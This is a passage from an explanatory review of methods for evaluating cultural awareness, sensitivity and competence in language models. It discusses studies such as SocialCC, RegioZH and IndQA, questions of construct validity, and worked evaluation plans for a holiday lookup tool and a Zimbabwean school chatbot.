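Some of the questions are flawed. "Which climate zone does the country belong to?" has no sensible answer when no country is named. Three pairs of questions cover nearly the same fact, such as which side of the road people drive on and which side of the car the driver sits on, so there are fewer than 25 independent questions.

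The test also used only one wording per question. *Repertoires, Not Scores* argues that existing benchmarks can't distinguish competent adaptation to context from random sensitivity to wording. It proposes dividing how much a model's preferences shift across meaningful contexts by how much they shift across incidental changes. If naming Kenya moved the probability of "left" by 50 percentage points and a trivial rewording moved it by 10, the ratio would be 5. A ratio near 1 would mean the country's name had about as much effect as the rewording.

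Saha and colleagues present the test only as an illustration, and it provides almost no evidence about current models. It would also be hard to repeat on them, because the companies behind closed models may not reveal the probabilities. The one-word format also excludes the best answer, that it depends on the country. If a model gave that answer every time, the entropy of its replies would be zero, and it would wrongly appear unaware of the variation.

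### Newer models and the size of cultural differences

In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) tested variational awareness in much stronger models. They used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate each of 15 behaviours was in ten situations. They had GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimate every society's average ratings.

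The models' estimates varied between societies only 43% to 49% as much as the survey averages did. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were more accepting of a behaviour, with average correlations of 0.23 to 0.33. They did better on kissing and flirting than on ordinary behaviours such as talking or reading a newspaper, perhaps because people write more about cultural differences in what counts as vulgar.

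The survey samples were not nationally representative, and on average 70% of respondents were students. That probably isn't the main explanation, because the averages for students alone were almost identical to those for the full samples, and asking GPT-5 about students barely improved its estimates. The prompts may also not have brought out everything the models had learned. Still, the models didn't compress ratings in general, since within each society their ratings varied more across scenarios than the survey ratings did.

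When the question named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth the United States came second. But these answers weren't especially close to Americans' survey responses. The models defaulted to their own estimates of how Americans would respond, which is harder to detect than a default to Americans' real responses.

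Other studies found similar defaults. Miao and colleagues asked models where a user came from without giving them any clue. Qwen3-VL-8B declined to guess, while the larger 32B version named the United States 94% of the time. Mor-Lan and colleagues repeated their questions with the place named, which should have removed the ambiguity. Among models with over 70% accuracy, the more accurate ones tended to have a larger share of American answers among their errors (r = 0.64). Defaulting to American answers therefore seems to be among the last errors to disappear as models improve.

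### The structure of cultural knowledge

*Measuring Meta-Cultural Competency* (ICML 2026) tested whether eight models capture how 170 countries resemble one another in nine domains, including food, religion, language, holidays and currency. The researchers asked each model the same question about every country, recorded the probability of each possible answer, and calculated how similar the answers were across countries.

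MBZUAI's *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026) describes the two numbers that summarise the result. Effective Rank measures roughly how many distinct patterns there are. It is low if all countries are alike and high if each has its own currency. The Spectral Gap Ratio measures how far countries agree. Together they give four kinds of structure:

| Example | Distinct patterns | Agreement | Structure |
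|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | Few | High | Nearly all countries look alike |
| Religion | Few | Low | Separate blocks around a few religions |
| Food | Many | High | Shared staples with local variations |
| Currency | Many | Low | Each country goes its own way |

For comparison, 80 people from 16 world regions ranked the nine domains by how much they expected answers to vary between countries. Instruction-tuned models matched their rankings better than older models did, but larger models weren't consistently better. Llama-8B did better than Llama-70B, and the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma did about equally well. The study didn't include any of the large closed models, so this pattern may not hold for them.

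A ranking of people's expectations is a weak standard because the people may be wrong. A model that knew more than they did about how holidays vary could score lower as a result.

The models' main error was to treat food as specific to each country, like currency, as if neighbouring cuisines had nothing in common. The researchers suggest that the models learned national dishes as separate labels. Shared training text could explain why different models make the same mistake. *The Culture Within* (2026) compared the distances between 75 countries in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models and found that these distances correlated at 0.70 to 0.86 between models.

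But the human raters also placed national dishes near currency, at the country-specific end, and placed only convenience foods near the common end. By the study's own standard, the models' placement of national dishes looks fairly reasonable. MBZUAI also reports that all eight models put food with currency and that GPT-2 always made countries look alike. These statements conflict if GPT-2 was one of the eight.

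### From structure to helping someone

The researchers then checked whether the structural scores predicted practical help. GPT-4o played users based on the real breakfast habits of ten volunteers, and six models recommended recipes to these simulated users. A judge scored 1,200 conversations on how well the recipe suited the user and how much effort the model had made to understand the user first.

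The Llama models, which had good structural scores, asked better questions and suggested more suitable recipes. Gemma did worse despite scoring well on factual benchmarks. According to *Measuring Meta-Cultural Competency*, the structural score predicted success with users from unfamiliar backgrounds better than existing measures did.

This is the most useful evidence so far that variational awareness matters in practice, but it is limited. The test covered six models from a few families, which is too few to tell whether the structural knowledge helped or whether Llama models just ask more questions. Seven of the volunteers rated a sample of conversations without knowing which model had produced them, and their rankings were similar to the judge's. However, they found the recipes repetitive and clichéd, so even the best model in this test may not have been very good.

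The user's background was also unfamiliar only in that the model had to discover it, and the model may have read plenty about that kind of breakfast. To test a culture a model can't have read about, evaluators have to invent one.

*Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (2026) includes a small test of this kind. It rewrites human norms for 15 scenarios, so that "pay respect to seniors" becomes "pay respect to children", and labels the characters' culture as unknown. A small Gemma 4 model did better with added memory than without, but its average score was still −0.033 on a scale from −1 (violating the norm) to +1 (following it).

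A reversed norm is also harder than an unfamiliar one, because the model has to override what it learned about seniors. A rule with no familiar opposite, such as always greeting the person nearest the door first, would be a fairer test of learning.

### A fourth level, a part of competence or something separate

Nejadgholi and colleagues, who call their work complementary to that of Saha and colleagues, place metacognition in their third level. But they also describe getting missing information before answering as a higher form of metacognition, which suggests a fourth level.

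Variational awareness doesn't seem to be a fourth level, because a model can ask which country a user is in while being poor at the other three. It doesn't fit entirely within competence either, because the model has to notice that the answer varies before any new cue appears. It is also partly knowledge, since it includes knowing how common different customs are.

Meta-cultural competence is probably best treated as a separate dimension. Evaluators can then test facts, framing and adaptation on both familiar and unfamiliar cultures, and score separately whether the model detects gaps in its knowledge. This is a judgement about clarity, as none of these studies measured all of these abilities in the same models.

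### Asking, hedging and revising

Suppose a user writes that their partner's grandfather has died and asks what to bring to the funeral in his village. A model could show meta-cultural competence by asking, hedging or revising, but it could also do any of these out of habit. Each behaviour therefore needs a control:

| Behaviour | Good sign | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | Asks where the village is or what religion the family follows | Include those facts in the request; the model shouldn't ask for them |
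| Hedging | Says that gifts of money are welcome in some places and rude in others | Ask something with one answer everywhere; the hedge should disappear |
| Revising | Drops its suggestion of flowers when the user says the family doesn't use them | Add an irrelevant detail; the advice should stay the same |

If the user names a village the model has no information about, the model should say so. It might describe customs in the wider region as a tentative guide and suggest that the user ask their partner. Raters should give no credit for a general remark that customs vary if the model then presents one custom as certain.

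Explaining things well also requires noticing what other people won't understand. In a 2025 study that MBZUAI describes, GPT-4o was tested on finding culture-specific expressions in book reviews, such as the American "home run" or the Indian "topper", meaning the best student in a class. Only 49% of the passages it flagged were correct, and it found 65% of those that human readers had identified. It did about equally badly across cultures, so the problem wasn't just unfamiliarity with non-Western cultures. GPT-4o is an old model, but the test is worth repeating on newer models.

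Evaluators should also measure how much the user has to explain, because Saha and colleagues include efficiency in their definition. A model that gives suitable advice after one question is more useful than one that needs five, especially to someone who has just had a death in the family. The test prompt shouldn't tell the model to ask about the user's background, because most users wouldn't think to give that instruction. In the recipe study, the small model Aya-8B improved only when the researchers told it to ask.

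## Whether the levels form an ordered scale

If the three levels formed an ordered scale, evaluators could test only whether a model adapts in conversation, because a pass would guarantee that the model also knows the facts and frames them respectfully. Only one of the several meanings of "level" would justify skipping the other tests, although the word suggests this kind of order.

### Three meanings of "level"

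A lower level can be a *prerequisite* for a higher one, as subtraction is for long division. Levels can also differ in *difficulty*, so that fewer systems pass the higher one even though neither depends on the other. Or they can form a *sequence* in time. Most babies crawl before they walk, but some walk without ever crawling, so the usual order doesn't show that the first is a prerequisite for the second.

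Nejadgholi and colleagues don't say which meaning they intend, and the theories they draw on don't settle it. Bennett describes a sequence, cultural intelligence has four parallel parts, and Deardorff's model is a cycle. Their wording comes closest to a prerequisite, since they expect a competent model to start from a respectful stance and then adapt. They call competence more challenging, but they mean harder to evaluate, which doesn't make it harder for a model to show. Their warning that a model with a high awareness score may lack the other two levels is consistent with all three meanings of "level".

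Among the other schemes, the Interagency Language Roundtable's speaking scale explicitly makes lower levels prerequisites for higher ones. Fang and colleagues only hypothesise that their lower layers are prerequisites for higher ones, and they don't rank the five cultural subskills within the top layer.

### Testing for an order

Suppose evaluators gave eight systems one test for each level. These results are invented:

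| System | Awareness | Sensitivity | Competence | Fits a prerequisite order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Yes |
| 2 | Pass | Pass | Fail | Yes |
| 3 | Pass | Fail | Fail | Yes |
| 4 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Yes |
| 5 | Pass | Pass | Fail | Yes |
| 6 | Pass | Fail | Fail | Yes |
| 7 | Pass | Fail | Pass | No |
| 8 | Fail | Pass | Fail | No |

Systems 1 to 4 form a Guttman scale, which means you can tell from the number of tests a system passed which ones they were. For example, any system with two passes must have passed awareness and sensitivity. Systems 5 to 8 don't form such a scale, because Systems 5 and 7 each passed two tests but not the same two. Yet in both groups, three of the four systems passed awareness, two passed sensitivity and one passed competence. An evaluator who published only these pass rates would report the same order of difficulty for both groups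 and miss that the prerequisite doesn't hold in the second.

A few systems like 7 and 8 wouldn't be enough to reject a prerequisite. Test results can be wrong, and System 8 might pass awareness if the pass mark were a little lower. Evaluators would need to retest these systems with new questions. The scoring rules can also create an order artificially. If the rubric for competence requires respectful framing throughout, as the three-level definition suggests, no system can get System 7's results, and the absence of such systems wouldn't be evidence about models. To avoid this, evaluators have to score adaptation and framing separately.

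Even a perfect pattern could have another cause, such as large models doing better than small ones at everything. A better test of a prerequisite is to supply the missing ability. If a model writes a poor apology to a Japanese colleague, evaluators can put the relevant forms of speech in the prompt and try again. An improvement would suggest that missing knowledge caused the poor apology. Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did something similar in *Do Large Language Models Truly Understand Cross-cultural Differences?*, using a test of cultural concepts in Chinese and Spanish. Models did better when the prompt explained the concepts, and larger models gained more. That supports a link between knowledge and understanding, although the test didn't cover adaptation in conversation.

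Difficulty is hard to compare between levels. Models scored much higher on CultureConverse's conversations than on CulturALL's questions, but this doesn't show that conversation is easier than knowledge, because CulturALL leaves out the easiest questions. A fair comparison would test the same custom at each level. For example, an evaluator could ask what a clock means as a gift in China, then ask for an explanation of the belief, and then mention a Chinese recipient halfway through a conversation about presents.

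Guo and colleagues also found an order of difficulty, but among topics rather than capabilities. They sort cultural content into three layers, with symbols at the surface, then rituals, and values at the deepest level. The models they tested, which included GPT-4o and are now old, averaged 0.05 out of 1 on metaphysics and 0.07 on spirituality. The models did relatively well on social order, which seems to belong to the same deep layer as those two topics, so difficulty didn't simply increase with depth.

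To test for a sequence, evaluators would have to follow one model through training and record when it first passed each test. Comparing finished models can't show the order in which a model gained its capabilities. Nobody seems to have done this kind of tracking for cultural capabilities, and the result might mostly reflect the developer's choices. For example, a model trained on respectful tone first and regional facts later would gain sensitivity before awareness.

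### Whether tests can tell the levels apart

Before asking whether the levels are ordered, evaluators need evidence that the tests for each level measure different things. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) gives an example from mathematics. Models' scores on two mathematics benchmarks should be closely related (convergent validity), and more closely than either is to their scores on geography trivia (discriminant validity).

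Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked both requirements in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. The 11 concepts they examined did not include cultural capability, but the difference between two of them, knowledge and reasoning, resembles the difference between having facts and using them. A knowledge benchmark and a reasoning benchmark often ranked the models as similarly as two benchmarks for the same concept did.

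They also tested whether assuming one underlying ability or two better predicted which questions each model got right. They scored predictions on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Assuming two abilities improved the score by only 0.011 when a knowledge benchmark was paired with a reasoning benchmark, and by 0.016 when two reasoning benchmarks were paired. Knowledge tests were therefore no more distinct from reasoning tests than reasoning tests were from one another. The method can detect real differences, though, since the improvement was 0.062 when tests of refusing harmful requests were paired with tests of wrongly refusing harmless ones.

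The scoring format often mattered more than the concept. Sharing a format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a concept (0.275 against 0.138) in a regression that included both. When Desai and colleagues distinguished only between LLM judges and all other scoring methods, sharing a concept no longer predicted similar rankings.

This is a serious problem for the three-level definition, whose recommended test format differs by level. If evaluators test awareness with multiple-choice questions and the other two levels with an LLM judge, sensitivity and competence may seem closely related only because the same judge scored both. The standard remedy dates from 1959, when Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring every concept with every method. Evaluators could test awareness with a quiz and with judged explanations, and sensitivity with judged replies and with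 a choice between two framings. If the two awareness tests correlated at 0.5 but judged explanations and judged replies correlated at 0.8, the scores would depend more on the use of a judge than on the level being tested.

A questionnaire in which models describe their own behaviour would be a poor additional method. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that models' descriptions of themselves differ from how they behave.

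A closed test of framing might also measure something other than framing, such as reasoning ability. BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, includes questions such as whether a man or a woman is strong, asked after a passage that doesn't contain the answer. A model may choose the man because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that the ranking of models by BBQ accuracy was closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other tests of bias.

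Researchers often use a latent factor model to work out how many abilities a set of tests measures:

x = Lf + e

Here x is a model's list of test scores, f is its list of underlying abilities, L gives how much each test depends on each ability, and e is error. If the three levels were distinct, two tests of sensitivity should depend mainly on the same ability, and a quiz should depend on it much less. Kearns describes an earlier study of 591 models in which a single general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores. Such factors are often proxies for model size, so Kearns built a version that includes size separately. Evaluators of cultural capability need a similar correction, because size alone could put Systems 1 to 4 in perfect order.

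The levels can be related, however. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that researchers should state how they expect capabilities to be related and then compare this with the scores. If awareness is a prerequisite for competence, their scores should correlate. The correlation is a problem only when it is as strong as the one between two tests of the same level.

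### People don't climb steadily

Bennett's stages are the clearest example of levels claimed to form a sequence, and researchers have tested them on people for decades, often to find out whether the stages are distinct. In the 2003 study by Hammer, Bennett and Wiseman, several stages merged. The study's closest counterpart to the final stage, integration, was a scale for people who feel rootless. According to EduTech Wiki, one statement on that scale is "I do not identify with any culture, but with what I have inside." Agreeing with this seems a poor sign that someone has reached the highest stage. Hammer later used five stages, combining defence and reversal as "polarisation" and leaving out integration.

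These analyses show which statements people tend to answer alike, but not whether people pass through the stages in order, which requires testing the same people repeatedly. *Representing the intercultural development continuum as a pendulum* (Acheson and Schneider-Bean, 2019) cites a review of studies that used the inventory before and after training, in which scores fell for 14% to 31% of participants. It also cites a study in which students abroad moved significantly in both directions.

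The declines are weaker evidence than they look, because measurement error alone could produce them. Suppose everyone truly improved by 5 points, but errors in the two tests gave the measured changes a standard deviation of 10 points. About 31% of people would still appear to get worse.

Observations over shorter periods are harder to explain this way. Acheson and Schneider-Bean describe research on students' journals, where opinions and emotions typical of different stages appeared within weeks of each other, and sometimes in the same paragraph. In 2005, Bourjolly and colleagues also called the process non-linear, reporting that a person can be at one stage at one moment and a completely different one at another. Bennett has since moved towards describing positions on a continuum, where one position predominates but others are also present.

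Acheson and Schneider-Bean suggest picturing development as a pendulum instead of a ladder. They also ask whether competence in one culture carries over to another. Schneider-Bean, an American, gradually learned to fit in with people in Switzerland, but knowing how the Swiss make friends may be of little use in another country. Perhaps people develop in a rough order within one culture and partly start again in the next.

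The human evidence is a reason not to assume that the levels form a strict order in language models, but it can't rule one out. Most of that evidence concerns stages of sensitivity, which the three-level definition largely places within a single level, so the evidence has little bearing on whether awareness must come before competence.

### What SocialCC found

Wu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *SocialCC*, came closer to a direct test by measuring several capabilities in the same conversations. Their 3,060 scenarios involve characters from 60 countries. In one, Jim from Thailand and Sasha from Morocco are planning work with Mary from the Netherlands. One model plays Jim and deliberately creates cultural conflicts, while the model under test plays Sasha. The conversation has three steps:

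1. Jim suggests working on 27 April, which is a Dutch national holiday. The judge records whether Sasha notices the conflict.
2. Jim asks whether the suggestion might be inappropriate. The judge records whether Sasha knows about the holiday.
3. Jim proposes overtime, although Dutch people place great importance on leisure. The judge records whether Sasha identifies this value, and scores the behaviour from 0 to 3.

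The first ability in Wu and colleagues' scheme, "cultural awareness", is closer to what Dev and colleagues call sensing. Wu and colleagues' "cultural knowledge" corresponds to awareness in the three-level definition. Their "cultural behaviour" resembles competence, though it also covers whether the characters achieve their goal. The table shows seven of the 14 models. The last column gives the share of conversations that earned full marks for behaviour, meaning that Sasha reached the goal without causing offence.

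| Model | Noticed the conflict | Knew the custom | Identified the value | Full marks for behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 69.2% | 58.1% | 44.7% | 57.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 68.3% | 52.8% | 41.5% | 51.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.8% | 45.2% | 40.7% | 50.6% |
| GPT-4o | 44.8% | 60.7% | 31.3% | 49.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.3% | 44.6% | 29.3% | 48.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 30.4% | 20.2% | 24.0% | 42.8% |
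| Llama 2 7B | 13.5% | 18.3% | 22.6% | 32.0% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that there is a significant gap between the knowledge models have stored and their ability to apply it. Their main example is GPT-4o, which scored highest on knowledge of customs but came fourth for behaviour, behind a much smaller Llama model. This shows that knowledge isn't sufficient for good behaviour, but the levels could still form an ordered scale.

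The opposite gap is stronger evidence against the idea that each level requires the one before it. Llama 3.1 8B noticed 64.8% of the conflicts but knew only 45.2% of the customs, so in at least 19% of the scenarios it noticed a conflict without knowing the custom behind it. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a model doesn't know that chrysanthemums signify mourning in the Netherlands but avoids them as a gift because they are associated with death in China. Similarly, all 14 models earned full marks for behaviour more often than they identified the value at stake.

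Both results could have less interesting explanations. Every scenario contains a conflict, so a model that flags everything will flag every conflict. A model may also avoid proposing overtime because it has learned that Dutch people value leisure, but get no credit for that knowledge because it never mentions it. The results make a strict prerequisite less plausible, but disproving it would require scenarios without a conflict and a separate quiz on the same customs and values.

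The averages for whole models look very different. Across all 14 models, the rank correlation with behaviour is 0.89 for knowing customs and 0.97 for noticing conflicts. By the standard of discriminant validity, the measures hardly look separate. But the models range from Llama 2 to GPT-4.1, so general ability could explain much of the agreement, and GPT-4o judged all the conversations. Even if these abilities improve together from one generation of models to the next, a model can still show one without another in an individual conversation.

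### Recognising a word without understanding it

*RegioZH* looks at smaller steps within knowledge. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,607 multiple-choice questions about expressions used in mainland China, Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore and Malaysia. In Singapore and Malaysia, for example, the Chinese words for "kick a ball" can mean Milo, a chocolate malt drink. A model that interprets the words literally will mistake a remark about Milo in a coffee shop for one about playing football.

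The 11 models averaged 60.9% on the questions from Taiwan and 31.5% on those from Singapore, on which people scored 79.5%. To find out why, Zheng and colleagues examined attention weights, which indicate how strongly a model draws on each word as it processes a text. GLM-4-32B gave more attention to regional expressions from Singapore than to those from the other three regions in this analysis, but it assigned the correct answers for Singapore an average probability of only 7.5%, compared with 34.1% for Taiwan.

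Zheng and colleagues suggest that the model recognizes the regional expressions without connecting them to their local meanings. That is plausible, but attention is weak evidence of recognition. A model might attend to a word because it is unusual, without recognizing it as Singaporean. Asking the model which words are regional and where people use them would be a more direct test.

Their other check, which compared the model's explanations of the regional terms with its answers, is easier to interpret. When the model answered a mainland question wrongly, it had still explained the terms correctly 50.6% of the time, so understanding the words wasn't enough. When it answered a Singaporean question correctly, its explanations were correct only 69.3% of the time, so a correct answer didn't guarantee that it understood the expression. Where the explanation was wrong, the model may have guessed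 the answer or worked it out from the rest of the sentence.

### Levels, components or dimensions

Awareness, sensitivity and competence are better called "components" than "levels", because nobody has shown that one is a prerequisite for another, that they differ consistently in difficulty, or that models acquire them in sequence. "Dimensions" would also be reasonable, but it suggests that evaluators can measure each one separately, which is doubtful given the high correlations across models. "Components" assumes only that they are different parts of responding well. The numbers 1 to 3 are still useful as labels if readers don't treat them as grades.

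Without an established order, a result on one component can't stand in for a result on another. Competence can't be inferred from awareness, as the earlier examples of measurement units and CC-Mediation show. In CC-Mediation, models recognized the kind of conflict but often handled it poorly. Awareness can't safely be inferred from competence either, because users may supply the facts themselves. A model told about the small office and the old friendship can adapt its apology very well while knowing almost nothing else about Japanese workplaces. Training doesn't guarantee awareness either, since two models trained on CultureConverse's conversations gained less than one percentage point on tests of cultural knowledge.

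A model can be sensitive without being accurate, since it can describe an invented custom respectfully. Adapting to a culture doesn't make a model sensitive either, unless the scoring rule for competence already includes respectful framing.

Limited inferences from one level to another are still reasonable. If a model correctly uses a custom that nobody has mentioned, it probably has knowledge of that custom. The correlations in SocialCC also suggest that a model with much better cultural knowledge than another will usually behave better, so knowledge scores could help a school draw up a shortlist. But a school that chose from SocialCC's 14 models by knowledge of customs alone would have picked GPT-4o, even though three of the others behaved better.

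## Choosing an evaluation and wording its claim

Since a result on one component can't stand in for a result on another, evaluators have to decide what a product needs before they pick a test. Nejadgholi and colleagues suggest using their levels at three points: to specify what a task requires, to design tests of the matching behaviour, and to state what those tests leave out. In practice this takes about seven steps:

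1. Describe the task and the users. Write down what people will ask, in which languages, and what a bad answer could cost them. "Helps staff abroad" is too vague to test, while "helps British managers in Osaka word an apology" is about right.
2. List the cultural behaviours that a good reply needs. Dev and colleagues have a list of topics that helps with coverage. It includes things people make (food, clothes), things they do (weddings, funerals) and things they know and value (norms, beliefs).
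3. Match each behaviour to awareness, sensitivity or competence. Asking which country the user means needs an entry of its own.
4. Choose the eliciting condition: closed questions for facts, single open prompts for framing, and conversations with a new cue for adaptation. Test the product that users will get, including its system prompt, search and translation.
5. Choose raters and scoring. People who know the culture should judge anything that needs interpretation, and evaluators should compare any LLM judge with them first. In *DIWALI* (2025), which tested how well models adapt texts to Indian settings, LLM judges rated every model's cultural relevance about 0.5 to 2.5 points higher than people did. The judges may have been too impressed by swapped names.
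6. Set a threshold for each behaviour, and decide what happens if the product misses it. Do this before the test, because afterwards it is tempting to choose a number that the product has already reached.
7. State what nobody tested, such as other languages, age groups or kinds of question.

Teams will sometimes have to go back and narrow their claim. For example, if they can't find raters who speak Odia, a language of eastern India, they have to leave Odia out.

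### A holiday lookup tool

Suppose a freight company builds a tool its dispatchers use to check when warehouses close for public holidays. Dispatchers in Rotterdam type short questions in English, such as "Is Surabaya open next Friday?", and the tool returns yes or no and the name of any holiday. It has to handle holidays that move with the lunar calendar and holidays that only one region observes, and it has to indicate when it can't determine the answer.

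All of this falls under awareness. Nejadgholi and colleagues treat broad factual knowledge as the minimum for a narrow question-answering system, and it is probably enough here, because such a short reply leaves almost no room for condescension. If the company later let the tool explain why Balinese warehouses close for Nyepi, a Hindu day of silence, it would also need to test how the tool frames the explanation.

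For the test, the company draws 50 questions at random from past enquiries about each of 12 countries, 600 in all. Staff check the replies against official calendars and mark each one right, wrong or declined.

The company can base the threshold on costs. If each answer saves €4 of a dispatcher's time and each wrong answer wastes a €200 trip, the tool breaks even at one wrong answer in 50, or 2%. This threshold is slightly too strict, because it assumes that dispatchers never make mistakes. The company requires the whole 95% confidence interval for the error rate to lie below 2%.

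In a hypothetical result, the tool answers 572 questions correctly and 4 incorrectly, and declines 24. Its error rate is 4 out of 576 answers, or 0.7%. The upper end of the interval is 1.8%, so the tool passes.

However, three of the four errors concern Indonesia. If half of the dispatchers' questions were about Indonesia, the error rate in daily use would be about 3%, and the tool would lose money. The other countries aren't safe individually either, since a country with no errors in 50 answers could still have a true error rate of nearly 6%. The company could describe the result in either of these ways:

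- Overstated: "Our assistant is culturally competent in 12 countries."
- Correctly scoped: "In October 2026, the tool answered 576 of 600 short English questions about public holidays in 12 countries, and 4 answers were wrong. Three of those concerned Indonesia, so dispatchers should check Indonesian dates themselves. We did not test questions about customs, questions in other languages or longer conversations."

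### A school chatbot in Zimbabwe

Nejadgholi and colleagues give the example of a school chatbot in Zimbabwe, which needs all three levels, and cite a 2025 UNESCO document about WhatsApp chatbots. Zimbabwe's education ministry launched the Learner's Hub Chatbot in April 2026 with backing from UNESCO and the United Nations Population Fund, according to Bulawayo24's *'AI will support, not replace teachers'* (2026). This may be the same project, but the launch reports don't confirm it. UN Zimbabwe reported that UNESCO and the ministry had also launched a WhatsApp learning service in 2020.

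NewsDay's *MoPSE launches WhatsApp chatbot to bridge rural education gap* reports that the Learner's Hub runs on WhatsApp and includes translation into indigenous languages. Nkala reports in *Government launches ‘Learner’s Hub Chatbot’ at ZITF* that it has an AI assistant for schoolwork and can refer personal problems to the ministry or to psychologists. One pupil the paper interviewed welcomed the chatbot but suggested adding more local languages.

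The following plan is for an imaginary chatbot of this kind. Its users are secondary pupils who write in Shona or Ndebele, the country's two most widely spoken indigenous languages, and ask about health, history and local customs. The chatbot drafts replies in English and then translates them. Evaluators score the translation because a respectful English sentence could become abrupt in Ndebele.

A good chatbot gets each community's customs right, discusses spiritual healing respectfully and adapts when a pupil's own family relies on it. It also tells a seriously ill pupil to go to a clinic. The plan covers this last behaviour, even though it isn't a cultural capability, because a chatbot that adapts too readily might not do it.

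Teachers, nurses, parents and recent school leavers from both language communities write the questions and the scoring guide. Nurses judge medical accuracy. Three people who grew up around traditional healing judge the framing and adaptation, and the report gives their disagreements as well as their averages. A language model plays the pupils, and local speakers check that its messages read like a pupil's.

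The results in the last two columns are invented:

| Behaviour | Test in each language | Minimum | Shona | Ndebele |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 200 short questions | 85% correct | 93% | 79% |
| Framing | 200 single replies | 90% respectful | 96% | 95% |
| Adaptation | 100 conversations, each run with a cultural cue and again with an irrelevant one | Revises at least 50 points more often after the cultural cue | 81% − 9% = 72 points | 58% − 14% = 44 points |
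| Dangerous advice | 300 conversations about illness | No cases | No cases | No cases |

The chatbot passes everything in Shona but fails on facts and adaptation in Ndebele. If the evaluators had averaged the two languages, the chatbot would have scored 86% on facts and 58 points on adaptation, and passed everything. Pupils might not notice the difference. Dev and colleagues warn that a model which converses fluently in a local language can give users a false sense of its competence.

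Finding no dangerous advice also has limits as evidence. If 1% of conversations about illness contained dangerous advice, evaluators would have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one case in 300, so seeing none is good evidence that the rate is below 1%. But if pupils had 10,000 of these conversations in a term, a rate of 0.5% would still mean about 50 with dangerous advice.

- Overstated: "Zimbabwe's pupils now have a culturally competent tutor."
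- Correctly scoped: "In simulated conversations with secondary pupils about health and local customs, the chatbot met our minimums for facts, framing and adaptation in Shona. In Ndebele it met only the minimum for framing. We found no dangerous medical advice in 300 conversations in each language. We did not test other languages, younger children or personal crises, and we don't know whether pupils learn more by using it."

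The second version is much longer, and a press office will want to shorten it. The sentence about Ndebele should be cut last, because it is the most likely to change what a school does.

### What reviewers found in 445 benchmarks

Most teams will probably use an existing benchmark instead of writing their own, so they need to know the common flaws in existing benchmarks. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks for construct validity. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for relevant terms, which left 2,189. GPT-4o mini screened these down to 522, and 29 experts made the final selection and answered a set of questions about each paper.

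Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the papers, and their agreement was only moderate (an average kappa of 0.524). The exact percentages are therefore less certain than the decimals suggest, but the overall pattern is clear:

- 78.2% of the benchmarks came with a definition of what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.
- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.
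- 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matches with a recorded answer, while 13.0% used human ratings.
- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.
- 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations: define the phenomenon, measure only that phenomenon, choose representative tasks, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for test questions leaking into training data, use statistics, analyse errors, and justify the benchmark's validity. All eight apply to cultural tests, but some affect the wording of a claim more directly than others.

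Their advice on definitions includes measuring each part of a composite ability separately, which for culture means reporting separate results for facts, framing and adaptation. They also recommend stating which aspects of the phenomenon a benchmark excludes, which very few product announcements do.

Evaluators who want to measure only the intended phenomenon have to test other abilities that could affect the score. The chatbot might have scored 44 points in Ndebele because it adapted poorly, misread the pupil's message or didn't know the custom. Bean and colleagues suggest testing the necessary knowledge directly and adjusting the scores. Here, evaluators could look only at conversations about customs that the chatbot got right in the short questions. If the gap between Shona and Ndebele disappeared, the developer should first improve the chatbot's knowledge of Ndebele customs.

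At least 27% of the benchmarks relied partly on convenience sampling, or using whatever material was easy to get. A cultural test built this way could ask about festivals with long Wikipedia pages and leave out how people speak to a mother-in-law. The freight company avoided this by sampling its dispatchers' real questions.

For subjective scores, Bean and colleagues recommend that evaluators describe their raters and check whether groups of raters differ meaningfully. They also recommend analysing errors, which is how the freight company found its problem with Indonesia.

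They illustrate their advice with GSM8K, a well-known set of school maths problems. They consider it a generally valid test of such problems, but want more clarity when people treat its scores as evidence of general logical reasoning. People often make a similar inference about culture when they treat a model's knowledge of festivals as evidence of cultural competence.

### IndQA

The review covered conference papers, so it left out benchmarks that companies release on their own websites. One of these is IndQA, OpenAI's test of Indian culture and languages. *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes 2,278 questions in 12 languages, including Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. They cover ten subjects, such as food, law and ethics, literature, and religion. The 261 Indian experts who wrote and reviewed the questions include a Tamil poet, a professor who specialises in Odishan temples and a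 chess grandmaster.

The experts also wrote an ideal answer to each question and a list of criteria, each worth a set number of points. A language model checks which criteria a reply meets, and the reply's score is the share of the available points it earns. For example, a hypothetical rubric for a question about a funeral custom gives six points for the facts, two for mentioning regional differences and two for avoiding a judgemental tone. A reply that was condescending but otherwise complete would score 80%, the same as a respectful reply that left out only the regional differences.

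IndQA therefore mainly supports claims about awareness, including the ability to reason with cultural knowledge. OpenAI says the criteria list things to avoid as well as things to include, so some may well concern framing. But the total score doesn't separate the criteria about framing from the rest. IndQA also scores only one reply to each prompt, so it provides no evidence of competence.

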